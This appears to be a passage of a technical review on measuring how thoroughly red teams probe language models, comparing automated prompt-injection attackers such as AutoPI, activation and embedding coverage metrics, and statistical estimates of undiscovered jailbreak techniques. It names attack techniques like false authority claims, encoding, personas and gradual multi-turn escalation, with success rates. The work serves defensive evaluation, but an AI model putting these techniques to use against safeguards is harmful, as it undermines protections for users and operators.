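AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis released in November 2026, works through the 132 sub-techniques in PIAtlas, a published list. In each scenario, it first tries an attack template that comes with the benchmark. A language model then writes one short injection for each sub-technique and, if the injection fails, rewrites it up to three times using feedback from a judge. This allows up to 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario, but the search stops at the first success.

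The main test used Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, as the target in 949 AgentDojo scenarios. In each scenario, a program checks whether the AI agent carried out the attacker's instruction. The same test was also run with three other automated attackers. Climbing the Hill is trained with reinforcement learning before the attack, PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, and AutoDojo uses a language model to optimise injections for each target.

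To compare the attackers' techniques, Damianakis and Psounis took each attacker's first success in every scenario it broke. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the techniques in each text three times, without being told who wrote it or which technique the attacker intended. A technique counted if it was labelled in at least two of the three passes.

| Attacker | ASR by scenario | Techniques with a success, of 34 | Sub-techniques with a success, of 132 |
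|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, refining the template only | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, sweep without rewrites | 24.4% | 26 | 54 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% on the three easier task sets | 21 | 38 |

Climbing the Hill used two thirds as many techniques as the full sweep but broke about twice as many scenarios. More than 99% of its successes included a false claim of authority.

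The ASRs and technique counts come from runs with different computing budgets. To compare ASRs fairly, Damianakis and Psounis gave most attackers about the same budget as the full sweep, including any training. That allowed 529 attempts per scenario with AutoPI but only 41 with Climbing the Hill and 32 with PIMiner. AutoDojo used about three times that budget. The technique counts for the three rivals come from longer runs, which helped them, so AutoPI's lead in coverage would be at least as large on equal budgets.

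AutoPI was the only attacker to succeed with six of the techniques, including encoding, switching languages and fiction. It did not succeed with fragmentation, rewording or emotional appeal, but other attackers did. Together, the four attackers succeeded with all 34 techniques on the list, so AutoPI's lack of success with those three is not evidence that the model resists them.

However, an attacker that "succeeded with" a technique may not have needed it, because the labels show only that the technique was present in a successful injection. The rivals' successful injections have five or six sub-technique labels on average, compared with about two for the injections from AutoPI's sweep. Even if one of five sub-techniques would have been enough, the other four still count towards coverage. This probably inflates the rivals' coverage more than AutoPI's.

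### Does the lead survive other measures?

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique, so Damianakis and Psounis repeatedly drew 98 successes at random from each attacker and counted the distinct techniques in each sample. AutoPI's full sweep averaged 22.9 techniques per sample, PIMiner 20.4, AutoDojo 18.9 and Climbing the Hill 16.5.

AutoPI's lead over PIMiner is much smaller here than in the full data, where it is 31 techniques to 22. PIMiner uses most of its techniques within the first 98 successes, while AutoPI keeps adding new ones after that, so many of AutoPI's extra techniques must be rare among its successes. For example, only 16 of its successes used scenario framing, but those 16 included all four techniques in that class.

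The ranking reverses at very small sample sizes. With eight successes each, PIMiner averages 14.3 techniques and AutoPI 10.1, because PIMiner puts more techniques into each injection. AutoPI leads only from about 60 successes onward. On IPI Arena, a benchmark with 41 scenarios, no attacker had more than 13 labelled successes, and PIMiner and Climbing the Hill both showed more techniques than AutoPI.

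Another check measures how much an attacker repeats itself. The Jaccard distance between two sets of techniques is 1 minus the number they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If one injection uses an authority claim, urgency and a persona, and another uses an authority claim, urgency and encoding, they share two of four techniques, so the distance between them is 0.5. The average distance between successful injections was 0.75 for AutoPI, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. This measure favors AutoPI because its injections have fewer labels, and smaller sets overlap less by chance.

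### Searching and scoring with the same list

A more basic objection is that AutoPI searches with PIAtlas and is then scored with PIAtlas, while the attackers it is compared with search without it. An attacker instructed to try every entry on a list would very likely cover more entries than one without the list.

Blind labelling removes part of the problem. When the sweep broke a scenario without the template or any rewrites, the labels included the intended technique 78% of the time, so the labeller was not simply repeating AutoPI's instructions. But blind labelling cannot correct the list itself, so a rival that invented a technique PIAtlas lacks would get no credit for it.

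Embedding distances can be used to check variety without the taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis replaced the goal and names in each injection with placeholders and measured how far apart the embeddings of the resulting texts were. With 98 successes each, the average distance was 0.47 for AutoPI and 0.45 for PIMiner. With a different embedding model, it was 0.53 for PIMiner and at most 0.50 for AutoPI. The distances confirm that AutoPI's successes are more varied than AutoDojo's, but they don't clearly confirm AutoPI's lead over PIMiner.

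AutoPI's use of the benchmark template lowers its scores here. The template alone broke 98 scenarios, almost a quarter of the full sweep's successes, and those injections are identical apart from the goal. On scenarios that the template didn't break, AutoPI's successes were the most varied under both embedding models. They also covered more techniques, an average of 26.0 per sample of 132 successes, compared with 20.8 for PIMiner.

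A stronger test would score the same successes with a list that AutoPI had never used, such as the 35 tactics in the self-play study. If AutoPI still came first, its lead would be hard to attribute to the choice of taxonomy.

The attacker can also write its own list. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) has a language model invent and refine strategies against models that read images, then measures the embedding distances between the strategies. This can credit a technique nobody had listed. But two attackers with different lists are hard to compare, and more colourful descriptions might raise the score without making the attacks more different.

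### Very few successes against Claude Haiku 5.5

Damianakis and Psounis also ran the attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 sampled scenarios. AutoPI's full sweep broke six, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke five each, and AutoDojo broke four of the 57 it could attempt. The benchmark template alone broke four.

For these small samples, a technique counted only if all three readings found it. AutoPI succeeded with nine techniques, Climbing the Hill with seven, PIMiner with four and AutoDojo with one. All four of AutoDojo's successes used the same text, which simply stated the attacker's goal.

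In the paper's abstract, AutoPI has 20% to 50% higher ASR and covers 25% to 400% more classes than its rivals. These percentages are correct but misleading, because AutoPI succeeded in only one or two more scenarios and covered five classes, while its rivals covered one to four. One more success by any attacker could change the ranking. AutoPI also had up to 529 attempts per scenario, compared with 100 for Climbing the Hill and 30 for AutoDojo, and the comparison doesn't adjust for cost.

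All four attackers mostly failed. If an attacker succeeds only five times, its low coverage mainly reflects the target's resistance to that attacker.

### Success rate against coverage

When AutoPI spends all 529 attempts rewriting the benchmark template, it breaks 67.0% of the AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, compared with 42.9% for the full sweep. But it succeeds with only 20 techniques, all of which appear within the first 100 attempts, while the sweep finds 24 by then and 31 in total.

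A team with enough compute can run both searches, so the trade-off between attack success rate and coverage depends largely on the compute budget. Together, the two searches broke 70.6% of the scenarios and covered 32 techniques, using about 1.75 times as much compute as the sweep alone.

Rewriting a template also works only if the template is good. AgentDojo's template broke none of the 41 scenarios on IPI Arena. With 529 attempts, rewriting it broke 12 scenarios, while the sweep broke 14.

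*ASPIRE* is a different example of the trade-off. It counts successful combinations of consequence, injection method and environment. The system, built mostly by Google researchers, has one component that explores new kinds of vulnerability and another that repairs and extends promising attacks.

| Version of ASPIRE | ASR | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploiting only | 45.5% | 24 |
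| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploiting alone had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than exploring alone but found less than a third as many combinations. The version that did both had the highest ASR and found the most combinations. Exploration gives exploitation more to work with, and exploitation can turn near misses into new successes. Exploiting alone may look especially narrow because it could use only ideas from an initial survey of the target.

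ASPIRE's score and AutoPI's measure different things. ASPIRE's 96 combinations include 43 consequences but only six injection methods, so most of the variety is in what the attacker achieves and where it places the text. That variety matters for securing an agent but adds little to a list of jailbreak techniques. ASPIRE's score is also a raw count, so it doesn't show what share of the possible combinations ASPIRE found.

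The choice of score can change which defence looks best. ASPIRE attacked the same kind of agent with three defences:

| Defence | ASR on AgentDojo | ASR on AgentDyn | Distinct combinations | Injection methods that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 | 6 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 | 6 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 | 6 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 | 6 |

PI-Guard lowers the attack success rate the most on both benchmarks, but MELON removes the most combinations. None of the three defenses completely stops any of the six attack methods. A developer choosing between PI-Guard and MELON would need to know which combinations remain, since neither total measures how much harm those combinations could do.

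### Why the scores reveal little about combinations

AutoPI aims for one sub-technique per injection. Some of its injections contain other sub-techniques by accident, but it doesn't search for techniques that work only together. Its coverage of 31 of 34 techniques therefore doesn't measure how many of the 561 possible pairs work.

Testing the pairs in the same way would be expensive. The 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 triples. One injection per pair in each of the 949 scenarios would take up to 8.2 million attempts, about 27 times as many as the full sweep. Damianakis and Psounis suggest limiting such a search to promising sub-techniques. This would cost less, but it could miss pairs whose sub-techniques look useless alone.

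Fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal worked only for AutoPI's rivals. These techniques may need others to succeed, and the rivals' injections usually contained several. They may also have contributed nothing to those successes, or AutoPI may have stopped before reaching a version that worked. Removing one technique at a time from the successful injections would help separate these explanations.

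## Coverage measured in text embeddings and model activations

AutoPI's coverage score counts only techniques on its list. Some researchers avoid lists by treating each prompt as a point in a space and measuring how much of that space the tests reach. The point can come from an embedding model, which needs only the prompt's text, or from the target model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. Either way, the score is informative only if nearby prompts tend to succeed or fail together.

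### Neuron coverage

The idea comes from tests of image classifiers. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. It was meant to replace code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network because the network runs the same code on almost every input. On three networks that recognise handwritten digits, the standard 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reviews later versions, which divide each neuron's range of activation into sections and count how many the tests reach.

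Neuron coverage turned out to be a poor guide to faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many sets of test images with the number of faults each set revealed, and rarely found a significant correlation. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) discusses evidence that searching for higher coverage finds fewer defects than following the network's gradients, which show how to change an input to cause an error. But retraining with the gradient method did not repair the defects that the coverage search had found, so the two methods evidently find different defects.

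In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) applied five of these criteria to jailbreaks on four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions, added 500 prompts of one kind and measured how much coverage grew. In the attention layers, neuron coverage grew by 3.2% with paraphrases of the earlier questions, 6.2% with plain harmful requests and 15.2% with attack prompts. A criterion that counts distinct patterns of the most active neurons grew by 33.0% with both paraphrases and attacks. Nearly every prompt produced a new pattern, so this coverage grew by about a third, as did the number of prompts.

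Attack prompts therefore activate neurons that ordinary questions don't, but the reason may have little to do with safety. The largest increase, 24.1%, was in Pythia-12B, which has no safety training for an attack to overcome. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in attack prompts may explain such increases.

They also tried using coverage to guide a search. GPT-4 rewrote five jailbreaks over five rounds, and the rewrite that added the most coverage became the starting point for the next round. The number of successful jailbreaks against Llama 2 7B rose from 6 in the first round to 32 in the fifth. With random starting points, it rose from 2 to 12. This is promising for a method that needs so few resources, but the trial was small, and the published counts don't show whether the extra successes used different techniques.

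A broader study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026), tested neuron coverage criteria on several kinds of language model and had less encouraging results. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. In 26 of 33 configurations, the criteria did reflect how varied the inputs were, so they seem to measure variety much better than they detect failures.

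### How RACC finds its features

Most neurons have nothing to do with safety, so Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, measure coverage along a few dozen directions in the model's internal states instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Run 100 harmful requests, balanced across categories of harm, through the model. Record the hidden state, a long list of activations, in each of four middle layers.
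2. Subtract the average state and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the states differ most. Keep the top 64.
3. For each test prompt, measure how far its hidden state lies along each direction.

The third step uses the formula

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀),

where h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x, μ₀ is the average over the 100 calibration requests and vⱼ is direction j. Wei and colleagues call each direction a safety concept. To interpret some of them, they read the prompts that scored highest on each, and found directions for deception, harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm.

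These are all topics of harm rather than jailbreak techniques, which is unsurprising because the calibration requests were chosen to differ in topic. A persona and a cipher used for the same request might get similar scores. The less important directions may not have any clear meaning, because 100 requests can define at most 99 directions and RACC keeps 64 of them.

RACC then computes six scores, three for single concepts and three for combinations:

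| Criterion | What the score counts |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Features that exceed 5.0 on at least one prompt |
| Top-k feature coverage | Features that rank among the two strongest on at least one prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Levels of strength reached, out of ten per feature |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters reached, out of 32 formed from the calibration requests |
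| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of features that both exceed 2.5 on the same prompt |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with at least one test prompt far from their centre |

### Pairwise concept coverage with four features

With n features and a threshold ε, pairwise concept coverage (PCC) is

PCC = (pairs i < j for which some prompt x has fᵢ(x) > ε and fⱼ(x) > ε) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Suppose a model has four features and a team runs three prompts. The threshold is 2.5.

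| Invented example | Deception | Harassment | Weapons | Self-harm | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | −1.2 | Deception and harassment |
| Prompt 2 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.1 | Harassment and weapons |
| Prompt 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.3 | None |

Four features form six pairs, and the prompts cover two of them, so PCC is 2/6, or 33%. Every feature exceeds 2.5 at least once, so single-feature coverage at this threshold is 100%. A fourth prompt that activates both the deception and weapons features would raise PCC to 50%.

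A prompt that activates all four features would raise the score to 100% by itself. A prompt with m active features covers m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the score favours prompts that activate many features weakly over those that activate two strongly. PCC also does not count the cases in which one feature is active and the other is not, which a covering array would have to include.

The prompt with the highest pairwise score in one of the benchmarks was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 of the 64 features and so covered 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs, or 14%. Wei and colleagues say that the prompt reveals interactions between safety concepts, but a shared vocabulary of privacy, crime and computers would also explain the score.

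PCA also doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive. Reversing a direction would be just as valid, but it could change which prompts count as activating the feature under the formula as written.

### What the RACC experiments found

Wei and colleagues tested the criteria on Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using harmful requests from two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench. They added prompts of one kind to a set of plain harmful requests and measured the percentage increase in each score. The table gives averages over the three models:

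| Prompts added | All six RACC scores, SorryBench | All six, ORBench | PCC, SorryBench | PCC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Paraphrases | 1.7 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 21.7 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 21.6 | 43.3 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7 | 17.9 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 12.9 |

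Harmless prompts hardly change RACC's scores, but they raise neuron coverage scores more than jailbreaks do. This makes RACC useful for sorting a messy collection of prompts. When half of a SorryBench collection consisted of paraphrases and harmless prompts, picking the half that added the most RACC coverage gave a selection that was 70% useful. Picking by neuron coverage gave 25%, worse than the 50% expected from picking at random.

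The evidence that RACC's coverage rises more for jailbreaks than for ordinary harmful requests is much weaker. On SorryBench, jailbreaks added only slightly more pairwise coverage (PCC) than ordinary harmful requests. The paper describes its criteria as robust to their settings, but its tables for Vicuna don't support this for PCC. In those tables, jailbreaks added less PCC than ordinary harmful requests at every threshold tested on both benchmarks. With the standard threshold on SorryBench, jailbreaks increased PCC by 1.6% and ordinary harmful requests by 9.8%.

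The absolute coverage figure also depends largely on the threshold. The same plain requests covered 77% of pairs on Vicuna with a threshold of 1.5, 32% with 2.5 and 15% with 4.0. On Qwen, they covered essentially 100% at the standard threshold before any jailbreaks were added, so the score had no room to rise. Wei and colleagues offer a version that sets the thresholds from the calibration data, which could prevent this, but they have published a test of it only on Vicuna.

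Coverage did respond to the range of topics. Sets of 100 prompts from ten categories of harm scored 72% higher on the three combination criteria, on average, than sets of the same size from two categories. Scores on the neuron criteria rose by only 1%. In another test, the combination scores fell by 34% when the test prompts shared no categories with the calibration requests. RACC therefore still relies on a list of harms, implicit in the choice of calibration requests, and can overlook kinds of harm that those requests leave out.

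A team could try to measure techniques instead by calibrating on one request written in many ways. Wei and colleagues did not test this.

### Do embeddings recover techniques?

Damianakis and Psounis tested whether text embeddings group attacks by technique. They embedded their 4,663 curated templates with a 14-billion-parameter encoder, once without an instruction and once with the instruction "Represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task."

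A clustering program that saw no labels then sorted the templates into 33 clusters. The researchers compared these with the 631 different sets of labels in the data, using adjusted mutual information (AMI):

AMI = (I − E) / (½(H₁ + H₂) − E).

Here, I is the information that the clusters and the labels share, E is the amount expected from random groupings of the same sizes, and H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two groupings. Random groupings score about 0 and identical ones score 1.

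The encoder scored 0.51 with the instruction and 0.36 without it, so a single sentence made a considerable difference. But simply grouping the templates by the benchmark they came from scored 0.40. Much of the agreement also came from the 2,000 formulaic templates of Agent Security Bench (ASB):

| AMI with the PIAtlas labels (encoders averaged over five runs) | All templates | Without ASB |
|---|---|---|
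| Encoder with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Same encoder without it | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Grouping by benchmark | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Without ASB, the instruction raised agreement by only 0.04, and the instructed encoder beat the benchmark grouping by only 0.05.

A more serious problem is that the clusters depended more on which benchmark a template came from than on its techniques. On a two-dimensional map with ten clusters, two templates from the same benchmark shared a cluster 98% of the time if they had identical techniques and 39% of the time if they didn't. Templates from different benchmarks shared a cluster in only 0.3% of pairs with identical techniques and 1.3% of pairs with different techniques, compared with 15% of random pairs of templates.

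The clusters therefore reflect technique within a single benchmark, but across benchmarks they mostly reflect each benchmark's style. A red team could copy one benchmark's techniques in another's wording and appear to have reached a new region. Two teams that test the same techniques in different house styles could also appear to have covered different regions.

The regions are also not clearly separated. The silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are compact and far apart, was only 0.12 for the instructed encoder. If attacks form a continuous spread, the analyst largely chooses the number of regions, and splitting or merging regions can change the coverage figure, as splitting or merging techniques can.

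### What activation and embedding scores are good for

Measuring coverage without a list of techniques might reveal a combination that nobody has named. If a persona and a cipher together put the model in an unusual internal state, an activation measure could detect this even if the team had recorded only two familiar techniques. Measuring a prompt's activations also takes a single pass through the model, while estimating the prompt's success rate may take hundreds of answers.

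These scores measure exercised coverage, which can include new states that aren't dangerous, so a prompt that the model firmly refuses can count as much as one that works. Scores can also rise with a change of topic or wording alone, so Damianakis and Psounis used embedding diversity only as a secondary check on AutoPI.

Activation measures also require access to the model's internals, so for closed models such as Claude and GPT, generally only the developers could use them. Each model has its own directions, so scores aren't comparable across models. RACC's experiments cover only models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether its features would work as well on much larger ones.

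The gaps are also hard for testers to act on. Learning that features 12 and 47 have never been active together doesn't give a tester a prompt to write, whereas learning that nobody has combined a persona with a cipher does. There may be no sensible prompt that activates both features. A program can search for one by trial and error, as in the Llama 2 experiment, so these measures seem more useful for guiding automated attackers than for showing people what they have missed.

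### Testing whether coverage predicts later failures

RACC comes closest to testing prediction in an experiment that chose attacks from a SorryBench collection where 70% of attempts had failed. After each method had selected half of the batches by the coverage they added, RACC had found about 110 successful attacks on average, compared with about 89 for the neuron criteria. This suggests that coverage helps pick effective attacks from an existing collection, but not that a high-coverage test set leaves fewer weaknesses for others to find.

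A better experiment would fix the encoder or calibration requests, the thresholds and the regions in advance, then score many test sets. The sets should be the same size, because larger sets tend to have both higher coverage and more successful attacks. Researchers could train a separate copy of a small open model against the successful attacks from each set, then ask people who had not seen the sets to attack the copies. If coverage is predictive, copies trained on high-coverage sets should have fewer remaining failures. This should also hold among sets with equal numbers of successful attacks and named techniques, because otherwise counting attacks or techniques would predict failures just as well.

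A test that requires less work would use jailbreaks that become public after a team has finished testing. Researchers would measure how often these jailbreaks fall in regions the team's tests missed, and compare that rate with the rate for new attacks that failed. The comparison is needed because any prompt with unfamiliar wording is likely to fall outside the covered regions, whether or not it works.

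## Attacks missing from the list and estimates of how many remain

A jailbreak that becomes public after a team finishes testing may rely on something missing from the team's list. The list may have left out a known technique, or the technique may be new. The jailbreak may also depend on a process that no single prompt contains, such as gradual escalation over a long conversation.

These gaps need different remedies. A team can fix an omission by reading other people's lists, but it can only estimate how many techniques nobody has described yet, and a process needs its own kind of test.

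### Omitted techniques, new techniques and processes

Omissions are the easiest gap to close, but adding the missing techniques lowers the score. AutoPI succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques in PIAtlas, or 91%. Adding six known techniques that AutoPI had never tried would lower that to 31 of 40, or 78%. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their denominator grows as people catalogue more techniques. It rose from 131 sub-techniques in October 2026 to 132 in November.

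Whether a technique is new depends on how broad the list's entries are. Many-shot priming, which fills a prompt with invented examples of the model complying, looked like a new kind of attack to many people. Damianakis and Psounis classify it as fabricated conversation turns, and they say their existing classes cover all the constructions people most often propose as new. A new combination of listed techniques isn't missing from the list, but testing each technique alone can still miss it because techniques interact. Automated search also produces procedures that don't derive from a listed parent. In *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system wrote 72 candidate attack procedures, 10 of them without an assigned parent, though it could see the existing procedures.

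Process failures are harder to fit into a list of any length. If a developer blocks the prompt an adaptive attacker found, the attacker can search for another. When an attacker applies pressure gradually over many turns, each message may look mild, and only the sequence is unusual. An attacker can also spread a harmful task over several conversations, each of which yields an answer that seems harmless by itself. A judge who scores one answer at a time would then record only failed attacks.

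FAR.AI's test and PIAtlas leave out most of this by design:

| Process | FAR.AI's test | PIAtlas |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | Left out | Labels the resulting text but not the search |
| Gradual pressure over turns | At most one fixed follow-up message | Labels each turn but not the sequence |
| Harm spread over conversations | Each attack is a single conversation | No label, because it classifies only text |

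Timm and colleagues leave out attacks that search against a live model because running them on more than a handful of prompts, let alone on every variant and every forbidden request, is too expensive. They exclude only attacks that use feedback from the target, so a prompt that another language model has rewritten once, without seeing the target's answer, still counts as static. Damianakis and Psounis leave out processes so that their taxonomy classifies attacks only by how the text is constructed.

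Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that a perfect score on either list would reveal almost nothing about a model's resistance to processes.

### What a reusable unit loses

One response is to turn published processes into list entries, as *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does for jailbreak papers. A language model extracts the method's steps from a paper, along with their order, when to use the method and when to stop. Fixed rules then turn this into a reusable package, which another model uses to write test cases for particular requests.

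Wu and colleagues point out that saving only a method's final prompt leaves out what access the method requires, what it varies in its search and how it selects among candidates. Their packages record much more, but still lose some information. In a sample of 30 packages from ten papers, language models judged 90% of the links between steps, such as preconditions, order and stopping rules, to be correct. Three of the 30 packages contained a severe error. Packages written directly from the papers, without the structured intermediate step, kept 70% of the links, though the two sets of packages may not have been based on the same source text.

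More is lost when the package runs, because the system writes all of the user's messages in advance. It adds the target's real answers to the conversation, but they don't change the next message. A package can therefore include a stopping rule that has nothing to act on. Wu and colleagues say that methods that adapt to the target would need additional logic.

They reran six methods and compared the success rates with those in the original papers:

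| Kind of method | Attempts | Original ASR | ASR from the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulates intent over many low-risk messages | 100 | 87.0% | 53.0% |
| Escalates gradually | 100 | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| Searches for persona prompts with a genetic algorithm | 520 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Restructures the request as a story | 520 | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Conceals the intent | 520 | 72.6% | 84.4% |
| Changes the linguistic style | 200 | 28.0% | 65.5% |

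The average hardly changed, from 72.9% to 72.7%, but individual methods changed greatly in both directions. The method that relies most on accumulation lost 34 points, which fits the idea that a fixed script loses something essential. Genetic search lost nothing, perhaps because the prompt it finds works without the search.

This evidence is only suggestive. The other method that escalates over turns lost just six points, each method had a single run, and the judges and samples often differed from those in the original papers. About 10% of all attempts had no definite verdict and counted as failures, which could account for part of any drop. Wu and colleagues don't name a cause. A red team that adds such a package to its list should still record it as a scripted version of the method, because a model that resists the script may not resist an attacker who adapts to its answers.

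### Estimating the number of unseen techniques

Ecologists surveying rainforest insects also have to estimate how many species they have missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. Each input is like a captured insect, and each distinct behaviour, such as a path through the code, is like a species. The main hypothesis is that almost all the available information about the missing species is in the rare species already found, since any search would have found the common ones.

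Suppose a red team has collected n = 200 successful jailbreaks, each of which uses one technique. Together they use 30 different techniques, of which f₁ = 8 appear only once and f₂ = 4 appear exactly twice.

The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next success will use a new technique:

f₁ / n = 8 / 200 = 4%.

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his work with Alan Turing on Allied codebreaking. Eight of the 200 successes use a technique that appears in none of the other 199, so a success picked at random has a 4% chance of being one of those eight. By the same reasoning, a success that arrives after 199 others has about a 4% chance of using a new technique.

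The Chao1 estimator gives the number of techniques that remain unseen:

((n − 1) / n) · f₁² / (2f₂) = (199/200) · 64/8 ≈ 8.

The total is therefore about 38 techniques, of which the team has found 79%. More precisely, eight is an estimate of the minimum. If technique i turns up λᵢ times on average in a sample of this size, the expected numbers of techniques seen zero times, once and twice are roughly

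Σ e^(−λᵢ), Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and ½ Σ λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first sum is then at least the square of the second divided by twice the third, or f₁²/(2f₂). The two sides are equal only if all techniques are equally common. If some are far rarer than others, more than eight are probably missing.

With a 4% chance per success, the chance of meeting at least one new technique in the next 50 successes is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. A related formula that Böhme uses for forecasts predicts that another 200 successes would reveal about five more techniques.

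The estimate of eight is also very rough, since the usual 95% interval runs from about two unseen techniques to 38. Fuzzing produces far more data. In one of Böhme's examples, a fuzzer ran 973 million inputs through an image library in a week and found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths. Few red teams will ever have enough distinct successes to make an estimate that precise.

Composites require a small change, because one success can show several techniques. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for this case. It records which species were present in each sampling unit, and the species' probabilities need not add up to 100%. If each success is a unit, the minimum of eight stays the same, but the 4% becomes the expected *number* of new techniques in the next success (0.04). If the eight techniques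 seen once all came from five elaborate prompts, the chance that the next success contains anything new would be 5/200, or 2.5%.

### Where the assumptions fail

These formulas assume that each success is an independent draw and that the probabilities stay fixed. Attackers often violate the independence assumption by copying what works. Suppose the people who found the eight rarest techniques had each resubmitted their prompt with one name changed. Every technique would then appear at least twice, f₁ would be zero, and both estimators would imply that nothing is left to find, even though the resubmissions added no information about what remains.

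Retiring each technique as soon as it works causes the opposite error, because the team then sees every technique exactly once. Good–Turing gives a 100% chance that the next success will be new, even if the team has already found everything that works, and the Chao1 formula above divides by zero.

Counting people instead of prompts helps account for copying. As a more general check, Liyanage and colleagues propose recomputing the estimate with larger or smaller sampling units. In fuzzing, they plan to compare units such as 15 minutes and 60 minutes across 32 real programs. In theory, unit size shouldn't affect the estimate, so clearly different results would suggest that the estimator is unreliable. A red team could compare estimates by prompt, by day and by person.

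The assumption of fixed probabilities fails when defences change. If a developer blocks personas halfway through testing, the first 100 successes came from a version that no longer exists, and attackers will move to techniques they had previously ignored. An estimate should therefore cover one version of the model and its filters, and a team has to start again after each update.

The estimate also depends on which techniques the labels distinguish, so one reasonable disagreement between labellers can roughly double or halve it. If a second labeller splits a technique seen twice into two techniques each seen once, f₁ becomes 10, f₂ becomes 3, and the estimated minimum rises from 8 to about 17. If the labeller instead merges two of the techniques seen once, it falls to about 4.

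If the labeller in PIAtlas cannot answer "none of these", it could also put a truly new technique in the catch-all category of plain commands, and the technique would never enter these counts.

Most fundamentally, the estimate covers only what the same search would eventually find. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. If a team generates every prompt from a list, the estimator can at best predict how many listed techniques will work, not how many techniques the list is missing. Likewise, a search that uses only single messages can't be used to estimate how many attacks would work through gradual pressure over several messages.

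A team with no successes, as in FAR.AI's tests of Claude and GPT, has no successful techniques to count. A method from fuzzing partly solves this problem. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), when a fuzzing campaign has exposed no errors, Good–Turing still gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. This works because harmless runs are also sorted into species, and a first error would belong to a new species. A red team could sort its failed attempts in the same way, but if it put all refusals in a single category, the bound would misleadingly fall to zero.

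### Checks with separate teams and later data

A second team can directly test the first team's estimate that about 4% of similar successes will use a technique outside its list of 30. If the second team works from its own ideas and collects 200 successes against the same version of the model, about eight should use a technique outside the list. If 40 do, the estimate reflected the techniques the first team tends to try rather than the range that works on the model. Both sets should go to labellers who don't know which team wrote which prompt.

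The overlap between teams also gives an estimate of the total. Suppose the second team finds 25 techniques, 20 of which are among the first team's 30. It has found two thirds of the first team's techniques, so its 25 are probably about two thirds of all techniques, which puts the total at 37 or 38. Together the teams have found 35, leaving two or three. This assumes that the teams work independently. Two teams that have read the same papers will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low.

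A single team can split its data by date instead. It would freeze its labels, make a forecast from the first 200 successes and check whether the next 200 contain about five new techniques. Böhme ran this kind of check on forecasts of how much of the image library's code a fuzzer would reach. Most were within a percentage point of the actual figure, but one was far too low. After ten minutes the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the code. The forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

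Böhme attributes the jump to the fuzzer's adaptive sampling. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches something new and builds further inputs from it, so one lucky find can lead to many more. Jailbreakers similarly build on a good idea once somebody publishes it. Forecasts for jailbreaks may therefore look accurate for months and then fail suddenly, and a few successful checks would not rule this out.

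Published papers are a poor substitute for a team's own later data because researchers have to present something new to get published. The 18% novelty rate in the literature measures how often papers describe new attacks, so it isn't comparable with the 4% here.

### Does breadth protect against unseen attacks?

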